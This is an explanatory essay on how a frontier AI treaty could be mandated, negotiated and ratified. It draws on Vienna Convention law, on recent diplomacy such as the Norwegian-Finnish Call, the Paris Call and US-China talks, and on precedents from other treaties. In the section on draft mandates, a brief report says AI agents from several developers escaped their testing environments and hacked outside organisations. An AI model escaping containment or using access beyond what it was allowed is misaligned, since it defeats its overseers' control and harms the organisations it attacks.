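# How an international treaty on frontier AI could divide mandate, negotiation and consent

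## The steps of making a treaty, and who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier AI developer is a firm that trains them. A treaty on frontier AI would be a written agreement between states that limits or supervises what those developers do. There are many ideas for such a treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies, from scientific panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. But a proposal becomes a treaty only if someone with authority formally introduces it, someone negotiates the wording, and each state then agrees to be bound by the result.

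In December 2026 no treaty limits frontier development. The closest is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which is binding in form but, by the Council of Europe's own account, leaves out national defence and (apart from some testing) research and development. It is not in force. In October the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed twenty-one signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Companies have made voluntary commitments, including an agreement top executives signed with President Trump in September, which The Brussels Times, in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, describes as mainly self-regulation. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super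 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a summit in Barbados by asking member states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a request comes before even the first step in making a treaty. The summit itself did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax noted in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

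### From mandate to withdrawal

Most of the general rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention is itself a treaty, and its history is a fair example of how one is made. The UN General Assembly called for a conference in resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna in the springs of 1968 and 1969, for about fifteen weeks in total, and worked from a draft prepared by a UN commission of jurists. They adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. It took more than ten years for enough states to commit themselves, and the convention entered into force on 27 January 1980.

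The convention covers written treaties between states, so a firm cannot be a party to one. It also doesn't cover unwritten understandings, whatever legal force they may otherwise have. The agreement Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November about keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI was probably unwritten, since VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from their meeting mentioned it.

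Treaty-making starts with a mandate, the decision that opens a negotiation and sets its subject, aims and limits. The Vienna Convention has almost no rules on mandates. Its rules begin once negotiators arrive, and each state, or the organisation that calls the conference, decides who sends them and with what instructions.

Negotiation is the bargaining over the text, from the first meeting to the adoption of the final wording. The legal question at this stage is whether a delegate has authority to act for a state. Under Article 7, delegates normally show "full powers", a document in which the competent authority of their state names them as its representatives, unless the practice of the states concerned makes it unnecessary. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no document for any step. Ambassadors need none to adopt a text with the country where they serve, and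 delegates accredited to a conference need none to adopt a text there, but neither position alone allows them to commit the state to the treaty. Conference delegates usually carry credentials, which the South African foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as a document authorising them to attend and, where necessary, to negotiate and adopt the text. An act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

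Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not bind any state. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must agree to the text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

The effect of a signature depends on the treaty. Article 11 lets states express their consent by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, or any other method they agree on. Under Article 12, a signature alone binds the state if the treaty so provides, if the negotiating states agreed that it should, or if the delegate's full powers or statements during the talks show that intention. Article 13 applies much the same rule to two governments that exchange documents instead of signing one. Article 14 covers the slower route, in which ratification follows signature; a delegate can choose it for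 one state alone by signing "subject to ratification". The drafters' choice in the closing clauses therefore largely determines whether any time passes between signature and commitment. A legislature that wants to examine the finished text needs that time, unless the national constitution already requires its approval before signature.

On the slower route, a signature still expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Article 18 also requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, which it can do with an announcement. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, as long as the wait is not unduly long. It is hard to say how far this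 would restrain states under an AI treaty. If the treaty capped the size of training runs, a signatory that rushed through an enormous run before ratifying would struggle to defend itself, but one that let its developers carry on as before probably would not.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state declares to the other parties that a treaty binds it, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's papers. Ratification consent is the approval that a domestic or regional body, usually a legislature, must give beforehand. People confuse the two when they speak of a parliament "ratifying" a treaty that it has only allowed the government to ratify. The distinction matters because the other parties rely on the government's act. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. Under Article 46, it cannot undo a ratification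 by showing that the government skipped a required vote, unless the violation was obvious to any state acting in good faith and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A state can invoke limits on its representative's authority to express consent only if the other states knew of those limits in advance.

Much of the delay tends to happen at this stage. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the stalled Council of Europe convention, lists parliamentary votes, consultations between ministries, legal reviews and the drafting of new domestic rules among the possible causes. It borrows the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit when they sign and can put off the burdens.

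A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiating states set the date and conditions. If they set none, the treaty enters into force only once all of them have consented. This gives each state a veto, so drafters have good reason to specify how many ratifications are needed. The negotiating states can also agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally in the meantime, which might appeal to them because AI could change a great deal during a ten-year wait.

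Under the default rules, an amendment does not bind an existing party that refuses it. For example, a treaty might set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing hardware above which a rule applies. If most parties lowered the threshold and a few declined, both the old and new thresholds would be in force, unless the treaty had its own amendment procedure. A state may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, a state has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

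### Three functions that look like one

The mandate, the negotiation and the consent are easy to confuse because one foreign ministry often takes part in all three. Setting the mandate means deciding what delegates may discuss, what they should try to obtain and what they must not give away. Negotiating means finding wording that other governments will accept. Consenting means deciding whether the state will be bound by the finished text, which is mostly a yes-or-no choice because the wording is already settled.

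A hypothetical country, Arvonia, is home to two frontier AI developers and joins talks on a treaty to cap training runs. The president's office writes the negotiating instructions, her envoy negotiates, and her signature alone commits the country. Halfway through the talks, the envoy accepts foreign inspectors in Arvonian data centres in return for a trade concession. The president rewrites his mandate the same evening, so nobody can object that he exceeded it. The legislature learns the terms only after she has signed. It has never heard the case for inspectors, and it declines to pass the statute that would make the two developers admit them. Once the treaty enters into force, Arvonia is in breach, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse. The next president withdraws under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

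Three bodies might instead share the work. The cabinet sets a mandate that calls for a cap and rules out foreign inspectors. The foreign ministry finds that no other government will accept a cap that nobody can check, so it settles for a few inspections a year and persuades a reluctant cabinet to let it sign. The senate, whose consent the constitution requires, votes the treaty down. All three have acted within their powers, but the other states have already made concessions to win Arvonia over, and those concessions are still in the text. If the treaty cannot enter into force without Arvonia, it will not take effect for any state.

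The second outcome is arguably the better of the two, because no other government is relying on a promise that Arvonia will not keep, but it looks worse from abroad. A separate power of consent can also help the negotiators, because an envoy who can truthfully say that the senate would never accept a clause can refuse it more firmly than one who answers only to the president. The damage in the second outcome comes from the senate objecting too late. Had some senators helped to set the mandate or followed the talks, they would have objected while the wording could still change. That would not guarantee agreement, since perhaps no text could satisfy both the senate and the other governments, but it would have exposed the problem before the treaty was signed.

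### The firms a treaty would reach

Two is a plausible number of developers for Arvonia. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international governance of frontier AI would need to focus on five to ten companies, because training takes so much computation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to train, ten thousand times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, which would take a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any organisation can raise that much. The hardware also comes from few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each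 of the dual-use goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers.

Those figures date from 2024. Statements from late 2026 are consistent with them, though less exact. In Barbados, Guterres said that two countries and a few firms hold most of the power to turn AI into a weapon, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the same summit, President Macron of France said that eleven AI leaders and eighteen heads of state and government were among the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement of principles. The two countries are surely the United States, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China, with DeepSeek and Alibaba. Belfield acknowledges that his count assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger concentrations of computing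 power. If better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, weakened that dependence, the list of firms would grow and become harder to draw up.

A regulator can name every frontier developer while there are so few, but this concentration also makes a treaty depend on very few governments. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that stays outside it (Article 34 of the Vienna Convention), so one with 150 parties but without the United States would not oblige the home government of many of the leading developers to regulate them. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

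Many people who want a treaty cite the nuclear precedent. In November the European Parliament passed, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, a resolution on AI that includes a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. But governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build frontier AI, and this difference matters at every step of making a treaty. A government that promises to limit its warheads can count its own stock and give orders to its own armed forces. A government that promises that nobody on its territory will train a model above some threshold must first find out what companies are doing, and then needs the legal power to stop them. Belfield observed in 2024 that until recently governments learnt of a new model only when its developer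 announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

For now, firms often make such decisions themselves. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. A treaty could provide that assurance, but only if each government knows enough about its own firms' work to vouch for them.

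The contrast with nuclear weapons is sharpest for the warheads themselves. Manufacturers of dual-use nuclear goods have long had to comply with export controls that their governments coordinate, and that part of the nuclear system is more like AI. The contrast would also shrink if governments took over frontier training, as they partly would in the American-led public-private partnership that is one of Belfield's four options.

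## Who decides what may be negotiated

A decision to open a negotiation is a mandate only if an authorized body instructs someone to produce a text. It usually also names a forum and a deadline. A call by thirty governments to "explore" a treaty would not be a mandate, because it wouldn't instruct anyone to write one.

A mandate is separate from a delegate's full powers. A delegate to a conference on AI incident reports could have valid full powers but no mandate to discuss a cap on training.

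An organisation's standing remit may also allow it to host treaty talks without giving it a mandate to start them, and the two are easy to confuse. The constitution of the World Health Organization has allowed its members to adopt health treaties since 1948, but they did not start on one until 1999, when their assembly set up a body to negotiate what became the tobacco convention. An AI agency with a broad founding statute could likewise wait years for its members to begin treaty talks.

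Some mandates are collective and cover all the negotiating states. Others are one government's instructions to its own delegation, which the other governments may never see. If all the states at a conference want to go beyond a collective mandate, the Vienna Convention does not stop them, and the treaty they adopt is as valid as any other. The mandate matters when they disagree, because a state that dislikes a proposal can object that the topic is outside the mandate, which is easier than arguing that the proposal is bad. Where decisions need consensus, one such objection can be enough to block the proposal.

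### Four ways of giving a mandate

An international assembly can give a mandate by resolution, even over the objections of the states that matter most to the subject, but it cannot make those states take part. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nine states that have such weapons stayed away, and the others adopted a treaty the following July. It has been in force since January 2021, and none of the nine has joined.

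A council of states can instead give directives to a negotiator who speaks for all its members, as the Council of the European Union does with the European Commission.

A national legislature can write the objectives into a statute. The best-known case is Trade Promotion Authority in the United States, whose 2015 version lapsed on 1 July 2021. Congress listed what it wanted from trade agreements. The president had to notify Congress ninety days before opening talks, consult its members during the talks, and give another ninety days' notice before signing. In return, Congress agreed to vote on the resulting bill quickly and without amendments. A president can negotiate without such an act, but foreign governments then have to worry that Congress will want to rewrite a finished deal. For AI, a similar statute would give legislators a say before bargaining started, which Arvonia's senate lacked.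 Passing it would require a majority in Congress to agree on what they wanted from an AI treaty.

Finally, leaders can jointly agree on instructions for their negotiators. On 1 April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev met in London and told their negotiators to start work on a successor to START, an expiring nuclear arms treaty. They named the subject as strategic offensive arms, set the aim of going below the limits in a 2002 treaty, and asked for a progress report by July. They signed the new treaty on 8 April 2010. Russia wanted to restrain missile defence, but that lay outside the stated subject, and the treaty barely addresses it.

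This last route is the fastest, and it is attractive for frontier AI because two governments host most of the leading developers. But it depends entirely on Trump and Xi, who have so far agreed to hold a dialogue, which doesn't oblige anyone to draft anything.

### What two mandates left open

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear weapon work. In December 1993 the General Assembly recommended negotiating a verifiable treaty to ban its production for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of some sixty-five states that acts by consensus. Its members immediately disagreed about existing material, because a ban on future production would leave every state with whatever stock it had. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, consulted them for months and reported in March 1995. His solution, now known as the Shannon mandate,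 kept the Assembly's wording on production and noted that any delegation could raise the question of stocks once talks began.

Talks on a fissile material treaty hardly began in the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, which met for a few weeks and was not renewed the next year. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out. Pakistan objects that a treaty that left out existing stocks would lock in India's larger holdings, while states with big stockpiles have worried about a treaty that covered them. Because the Conference needs consensus even to organise its work, the talks have not advanced since.

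On 2 March 2022, in Nairobi, the UN Environment Assembly gave a committee a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution, with the aim of finishing by the end of 2024. Negotiations began, but countries disagreed about what the mandate covered. The resolution called for a comprehensive approach to the "full life cycle" of plastic, which a coalition led by Norway and Rwanda took to include the making of new plastic. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil and petrochemical producers replied that the resolution's subject was pollution, so the treaty should deal with waste and not restrict production.

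More than a hundred states backed a proposal for a global target on plastic production at Busan, South Korea, in late 2024. That session ended without a treaty, and so did another in Geneva in August 2025. In February 2026, more than a year past the deadline for finishing the treaty, delegates returned to Geneva for one day to elect a new chair.

Clearer drafting might not have helped. A plastics mandate that openly covered production might never have passed, and no wording on fissile material stocks would have satisfied both Pakistan and the states with large arsenals. The vague wording postponed the dispute to the negotiations, where states might have resolved it by trading concessions but so far have not. An AI mandate could easily have the same problem, since the word "lifecycle" is already common in AI diplomacy. It appears in the first article of the Council of Europe's AI convention,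 but a separate clause excludes most research and development.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The nearest thing to a mandate for frontier AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page statement that Norway and Finland launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. In it, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when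 AI models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They came from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The number of countries had reached twenty-six by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and thirty by 22 October, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). The United States and China had still not signed at the end of October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

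The Call is not a mandate. The signatories acted as a group of leaders, and no UN body took a decision. The word "explore" means thought and discussion, and is not an instruction to negotiate. The Call sets no forum or deadline. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the leaders did not specify which thresholds would count or create a testing regime, and governments would have to negotiate those details. The leaders also did not settle whether the institution would need a treaty. The General Assembly can create a body by resolution, but it would be hard to give inspectors a right to enter data centres without the host state's binding consent.

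A member state could turn the Call into a mandate by tabling a General Assembly resolution that convenes a negotiating conference. Thirty countries are far short of a majority of 193, but they come from enough regions to make one imaginable. The conference would then follow the precedent of the nuclear ban, with the states that matter most absent. Trump told the Assembly that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), in which the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict controls, responded to the Call.

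The follow-up has been cautious. Norway and Finland hosted an online leaders' meeting on 28 October. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that twenty-two countries and the European Commission attended, while Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from thirty-one countries did. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, advised against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". He proposed voluntary workstreams led by small groups of interested countries, with a pilot for reporting AI incidents as a possible first step. Sabah reported that Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, suggested opening the international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country and having governments recognise each other's safety evaluations. Experts from interested states are to study how to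 make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

Further diplomatic steps followed in November, but none instructed anyone to negotiate a treaty. France led the Paris Call of 9 November, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a matter of "common responsibility". Its initial signatories were a handful of governments and about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to work on a public repository of risk assessments and on early warnings of serious incidents, but these commitments are not binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* explained. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation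 in multilateral forums, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain had not signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call at its launch. Guterres, who had welcomed that Call in September, made his own request for discussions in Barbados on 23 November.

Some critics think governments should not wait for a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says the European Union and the United States could already act by enforcing existing laws. Aguirre wants every country to introduce licensing and liability at once and to halt the most dangerous lines of development. The record on plastics and fissile material supports their point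 about delay. But governments can regulate at home while they negotiate a treaty, and a government that already licensed its developers would find it much easier to keep a treaty promise about them.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The "existing mechanisms" that the Call's signatories want to build on include two that the General Assembly created in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, assess the evidence, and report every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. The first opened in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) records that the UN convened all 193 member states for it. The next is due in New York in July 2027.

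The panel has already addressed frontier AI in a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. It released the brief on the day of the Call, and Guterres also welcomed it (WAM, 2026). The panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Such a finding can persuade governments that they need a treaty, as scientific assessments have done for the climate, but it does not start negotiations.

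The Assembly also confined both bodies to the non-military domain. That probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since states guard their defence programmes closely. That limit would be awkward to copy into a mandate. The same model can write software for a bank and for an army, so a government could avoid a treaty that covered only civilian AI by moving a training run into its defence ministry.

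### Three draft mandates

Suppose the General Assembly did decide to open negotiations, and its members had to choose between three drafts:

1. "To negotiate a treaty that limits the computation any developer may use to train an AI model."
2. "To negotiate a treaty under which governments examine frontier AI models before developers release them to the public."
3. "To negotiate a treaty under which governments share reports of serious incidents involving frontier AI."

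The draft on training covers a small number of developers and the governments that host them or their data centres. It leaves out companies that adapt a model someone else has trained, and everyone who only uses one, so rules on release or misuse would need a new mandate. It also requires the negotiators to use computation as the measure. If they later preferred to regulate models by their abilities, such as hacking, a reluctant state could object that this was not the agreed subject. The draft does not mention verification, although the General Assembly included it in its fissile material resolution. It also raises its own stocks problem. Developers that had already trained a model above the limit would presumably keep it, and countries whose developers had not got that far might see the treaty as Pakistan sees a ban on future production of fissile material.

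The draft on deployment involves many more countries, because any country where people use AI has an interest in what reaches its market. But it doesn't cover what happens before release. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, The Straits Times reported. A treaty about public release would not have covered any of those tests. Because the draft is limited to release "to the public", a developer could also keep a model for its own research, or sell it only to an army, without an examination. The negotiators could not negotiate a cap on training.

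The draft on incidents could include the widest range of actors. As Wong told the October meeting, most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from developers, but governments and businesses also encounter failures when they use the models. He compared this with aviation, where people report and study near misses as well as accidents. A strict reading of "serious incidents" could exclude near misses. The draft also covers only what governments do after something has gone wrong, so negotiators could not easily add a power to stop a training run, or even a duty to meet when a new model crossed a threshold before any incident had occurred.

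To avoid the choice, the members might copy the Call's phrases about standards, verification and thresholds, which would cover parts of all three drafts. But the negotiators could then disagree about what the mandate means, as negotiators of the plastics treaty did over "full life cycle". The signatories never asked outright for a slowdown, so a delegation that opposed a cap on training could argue that "standards" were never meant to include one.

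### How narrow a mandate should be

Wong's preference for starting small suggests a more general argument for a narrow mandate. It can be set out in four premises:

1. A treaty on frontier AI will achieve little without the few governments that host the leading developers.
2. Such a government will join the talks only if it can live with every outcome the mandate allows.
3. Each subject added to the mandate makes it more likely that one of these governments cannot.
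4. States can widen a small treaty later, whereas a large negotiation that fails leaves them with nothing.

If all four hold, the mandate should cover as little as is still worth having.

The first premise is hard to dispute while frontier development stays so concentrated. The second is weaker. Oil producers joined the plastics talks under a mandate whose wording worried them and resisted a production cap there, perhaps because they preferred having a say to staying out on principle. The third premise leaves out the bargains that a broader agenda makes possible. Arvonia's envoy accepted inspectors because he got a trade concession in return, and a mandate limited to inspections would have given him nothing to ask for. Pakistan's case is even stronger evidence against the premise, since Pakistan objects to a mandate precisely because it is narrower, covering production but not stocks.

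The ozone treaties are a good precedent for the fourth premise. In 1985 governments adopted a convention that mainly committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An AI treaty on incident reports might grow in the same way, especially if the reports alarmed people.

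The climate talks are less encouraging, and they show how a narrow mandate can leave out countries that a treaty needs to limit. In April 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention met in Berlin and opened the negotiations that produced the Kyoto Protocol. Their mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which it identified using a list in the 1992 convention. Kyoto entered into force in 2005. By about 2006 China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, but the protocol did not limit China's emissions.

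AI changes faster than national emissions do. Belfield's 2024 figures made large training runs look like the natural thing to control, but two years later the incidents that most alarmed governments came from AI agents that were being tested. A mandate written around whatever seems most dangerous in 2026 could look just as dated by the time the treaty enters into force.

The objection is sound, but it seems to apply more to defining the technology narrowly than to keeping the duties narrow. The draft on incidents could become "To negotiate a treaty under which governments share reports of incidents and near misses involving the most capable AI systems, as the parties define them from time to time." Governments would take on one modest duty and could update the definition as the systems changed. They would give up some control, because each state would be agreeing to report on systems that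 nobody has yet described, and the United States or China might find even that too open-ended. The treaty also would not stop a dangerous training run. States that wanted a cap would need a second mandate and the participation of the same few governments.

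## Who negotiates, and by what rule they decide

Once a mandate exists, someone has to decide which states take part, where they meet, how they adopt a text and who drafts it. Governments often argue about these questions before they discuss substance, because a state that expects to be outnumbered would rather negotiate where it has a veto.

### Setting up the talks

Two states can move fast because each has to satisfy only one other government, and three sometimes can too. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow and within two weeks initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That speed is a little misleading, since they had already argued about testing for five years, but the small size of the group helped. The three governments then opened the treaty to every state, and most signed within months. France and China,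 which still had weapons to develop, refused.

A conference of all states takes longer than a smaller one and lets many more governments ask for exceptions. But it also makes the text harder for other countries to dismiss as a deal that powerful states made for themselves. The leading AI states might not attend unless they start the talks themselves.

An existing forum has staff, rules and members from the first day, but its old quarrels and rules can be reason enough to negotiate elsewhere. In May 1996 a conference to review a treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions needed consensus, ended without a ban on land mines. That October the Canadian government invited willing states to write one elsewhere, and they signed it fourteen months later. At their final conference, where a two-thirds vote could adopt text, they rejected the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for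 Korea. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty.

Consensus means that a text passes if nobody present formally objects. A reluctant state risks less by attending under this rule, because it can block anything it dislikes, and the others tend to weaken the draft before it has to. Voting removes that power over the wording, but outvoted states can still refuse to join. At the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and thirty years later India still hasn't signed. An AI conference that decided by vote could probably include a cap on training runs in its treaty, but the United States would be more likely to attend one that required consensus, where it could keep the cap out.

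Whoever writes the draft has an advantage over everyone who must propose changes to it. If the parties draft together, each adds its preferred wording in square brackets, and the text can grow for years before it shrinks. A chair can shorten this process by offering a single compromise text, but governments whose proposals are dropped may call it unbalanced. A secretariat has time and expertise, but its staff answer to all the members and rarely propose anything bold. Expertise might matter more than usual for AI, because few foreign ministries employ anybody who could say whether a compute threshold would cover a given model. A government with its own testing institute could therefore supply wording that others cannot easily check.

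### Three treaties that many states negotiated

In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty and opened it to every member. A bureau of six officials, one from each WHO region, prepared drafts with the secretariat's help, and the members worked by consensus. They missed their deadline of May 2024. The United States stopped negotiating in January 2025, after a change of president, and the rest adopted the Pandemic Agreement that May.

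Under the pandemic agreement, countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers would share some of the vaccines, tests and drugs they make as a result. The hardest question was how this exchange would work. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) recounts that governments left that question to an annex so that they could conclude the agreement.

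WHO members also missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes one obstacle. The African Group wants states or regions to keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would then need one contract with a country or regional hub for access, and another with the WHO on sharing the benefits. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Members now aim to have one ready for their assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Formal rounds resume in January, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex, so five years after the talks began, it does not bind anyone.

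Countries without frontier developers want access to models and expertise, and the countries that host those developers may want cooperation on chips or inspections in return. This exchange is central to an AI treaty, but negotiators could easily put off settling its terms and then find that the treaty can't take effect without those terms.

The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons found it much easier to agree, because the nuclear states were absent. They met for about four weeks in 2017 and could decide by a two-thirds vote. The conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, issued a first draft on 22 May, and the conference adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it, and only Singapore abstained.

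The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, possessing and threatening to use nuclear weapons. But it leaves its parties to choose later which authority would verify the destruction of an arsenal, and no nuclear-armed government took part in the negotiations to say what it would accept. States without frontier developers could vote through an equally strict AI treaty. They would have somewhat more leverage than the supporters of the nuclear ban, since they could close their markets to uninspected models, but they still could not stop a training run in the United States.

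The Council of Europe, by contrast, softened its AI convention to keep the United States involved. Between 2019 and 2021, a committee produced a feasibility study, consulted more than two hundred participants and listed possible elements for a treaty. A new committee negotiated the convention from 2022 to 2024, with the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Its chair, the Swiss official Thomas Schneider, prepared successive drafts with the secretariat, and a group restricted to possible parties negotiated over them. Industry and civil society observers could attend only the plenary sessions.

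*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found from interviews that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, although only the 46 members could vote. The American delegation presumably had this influence because its signature was valuable. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a formal mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only the following spring.

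Hoxtell describes a choice between depth (precise and demanding rules) and breadth (rules that many states would accept). Germany, France and several other EU members chose breadth. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because the EU's AI Act would apply at home whatever the convention said. Civil society groups wanted independent oversight and outright bans on some uses, and warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would be little more than a declaration of principles. The finished convention exempts national security and, after a long dispute, leaves each party much freedom in how it treats private firms. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, but has not ratified. Hoxtell still sees a benefit in the compromise, because flexible principles may adapt to new technology better than precise rules would.

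### Starting with Washington and Beijing

None of these treaties both imposes strict duties and includes the states whose participation matters most. This is probably the best reason to begin with the United States and China alone.

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The September talks were part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led them. The officials who handle tariffs therefore also handle AI risk. They can trade concessions across the two subjects, but a dispute over chips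 could also stop the AI talks.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi's Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own statement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side.

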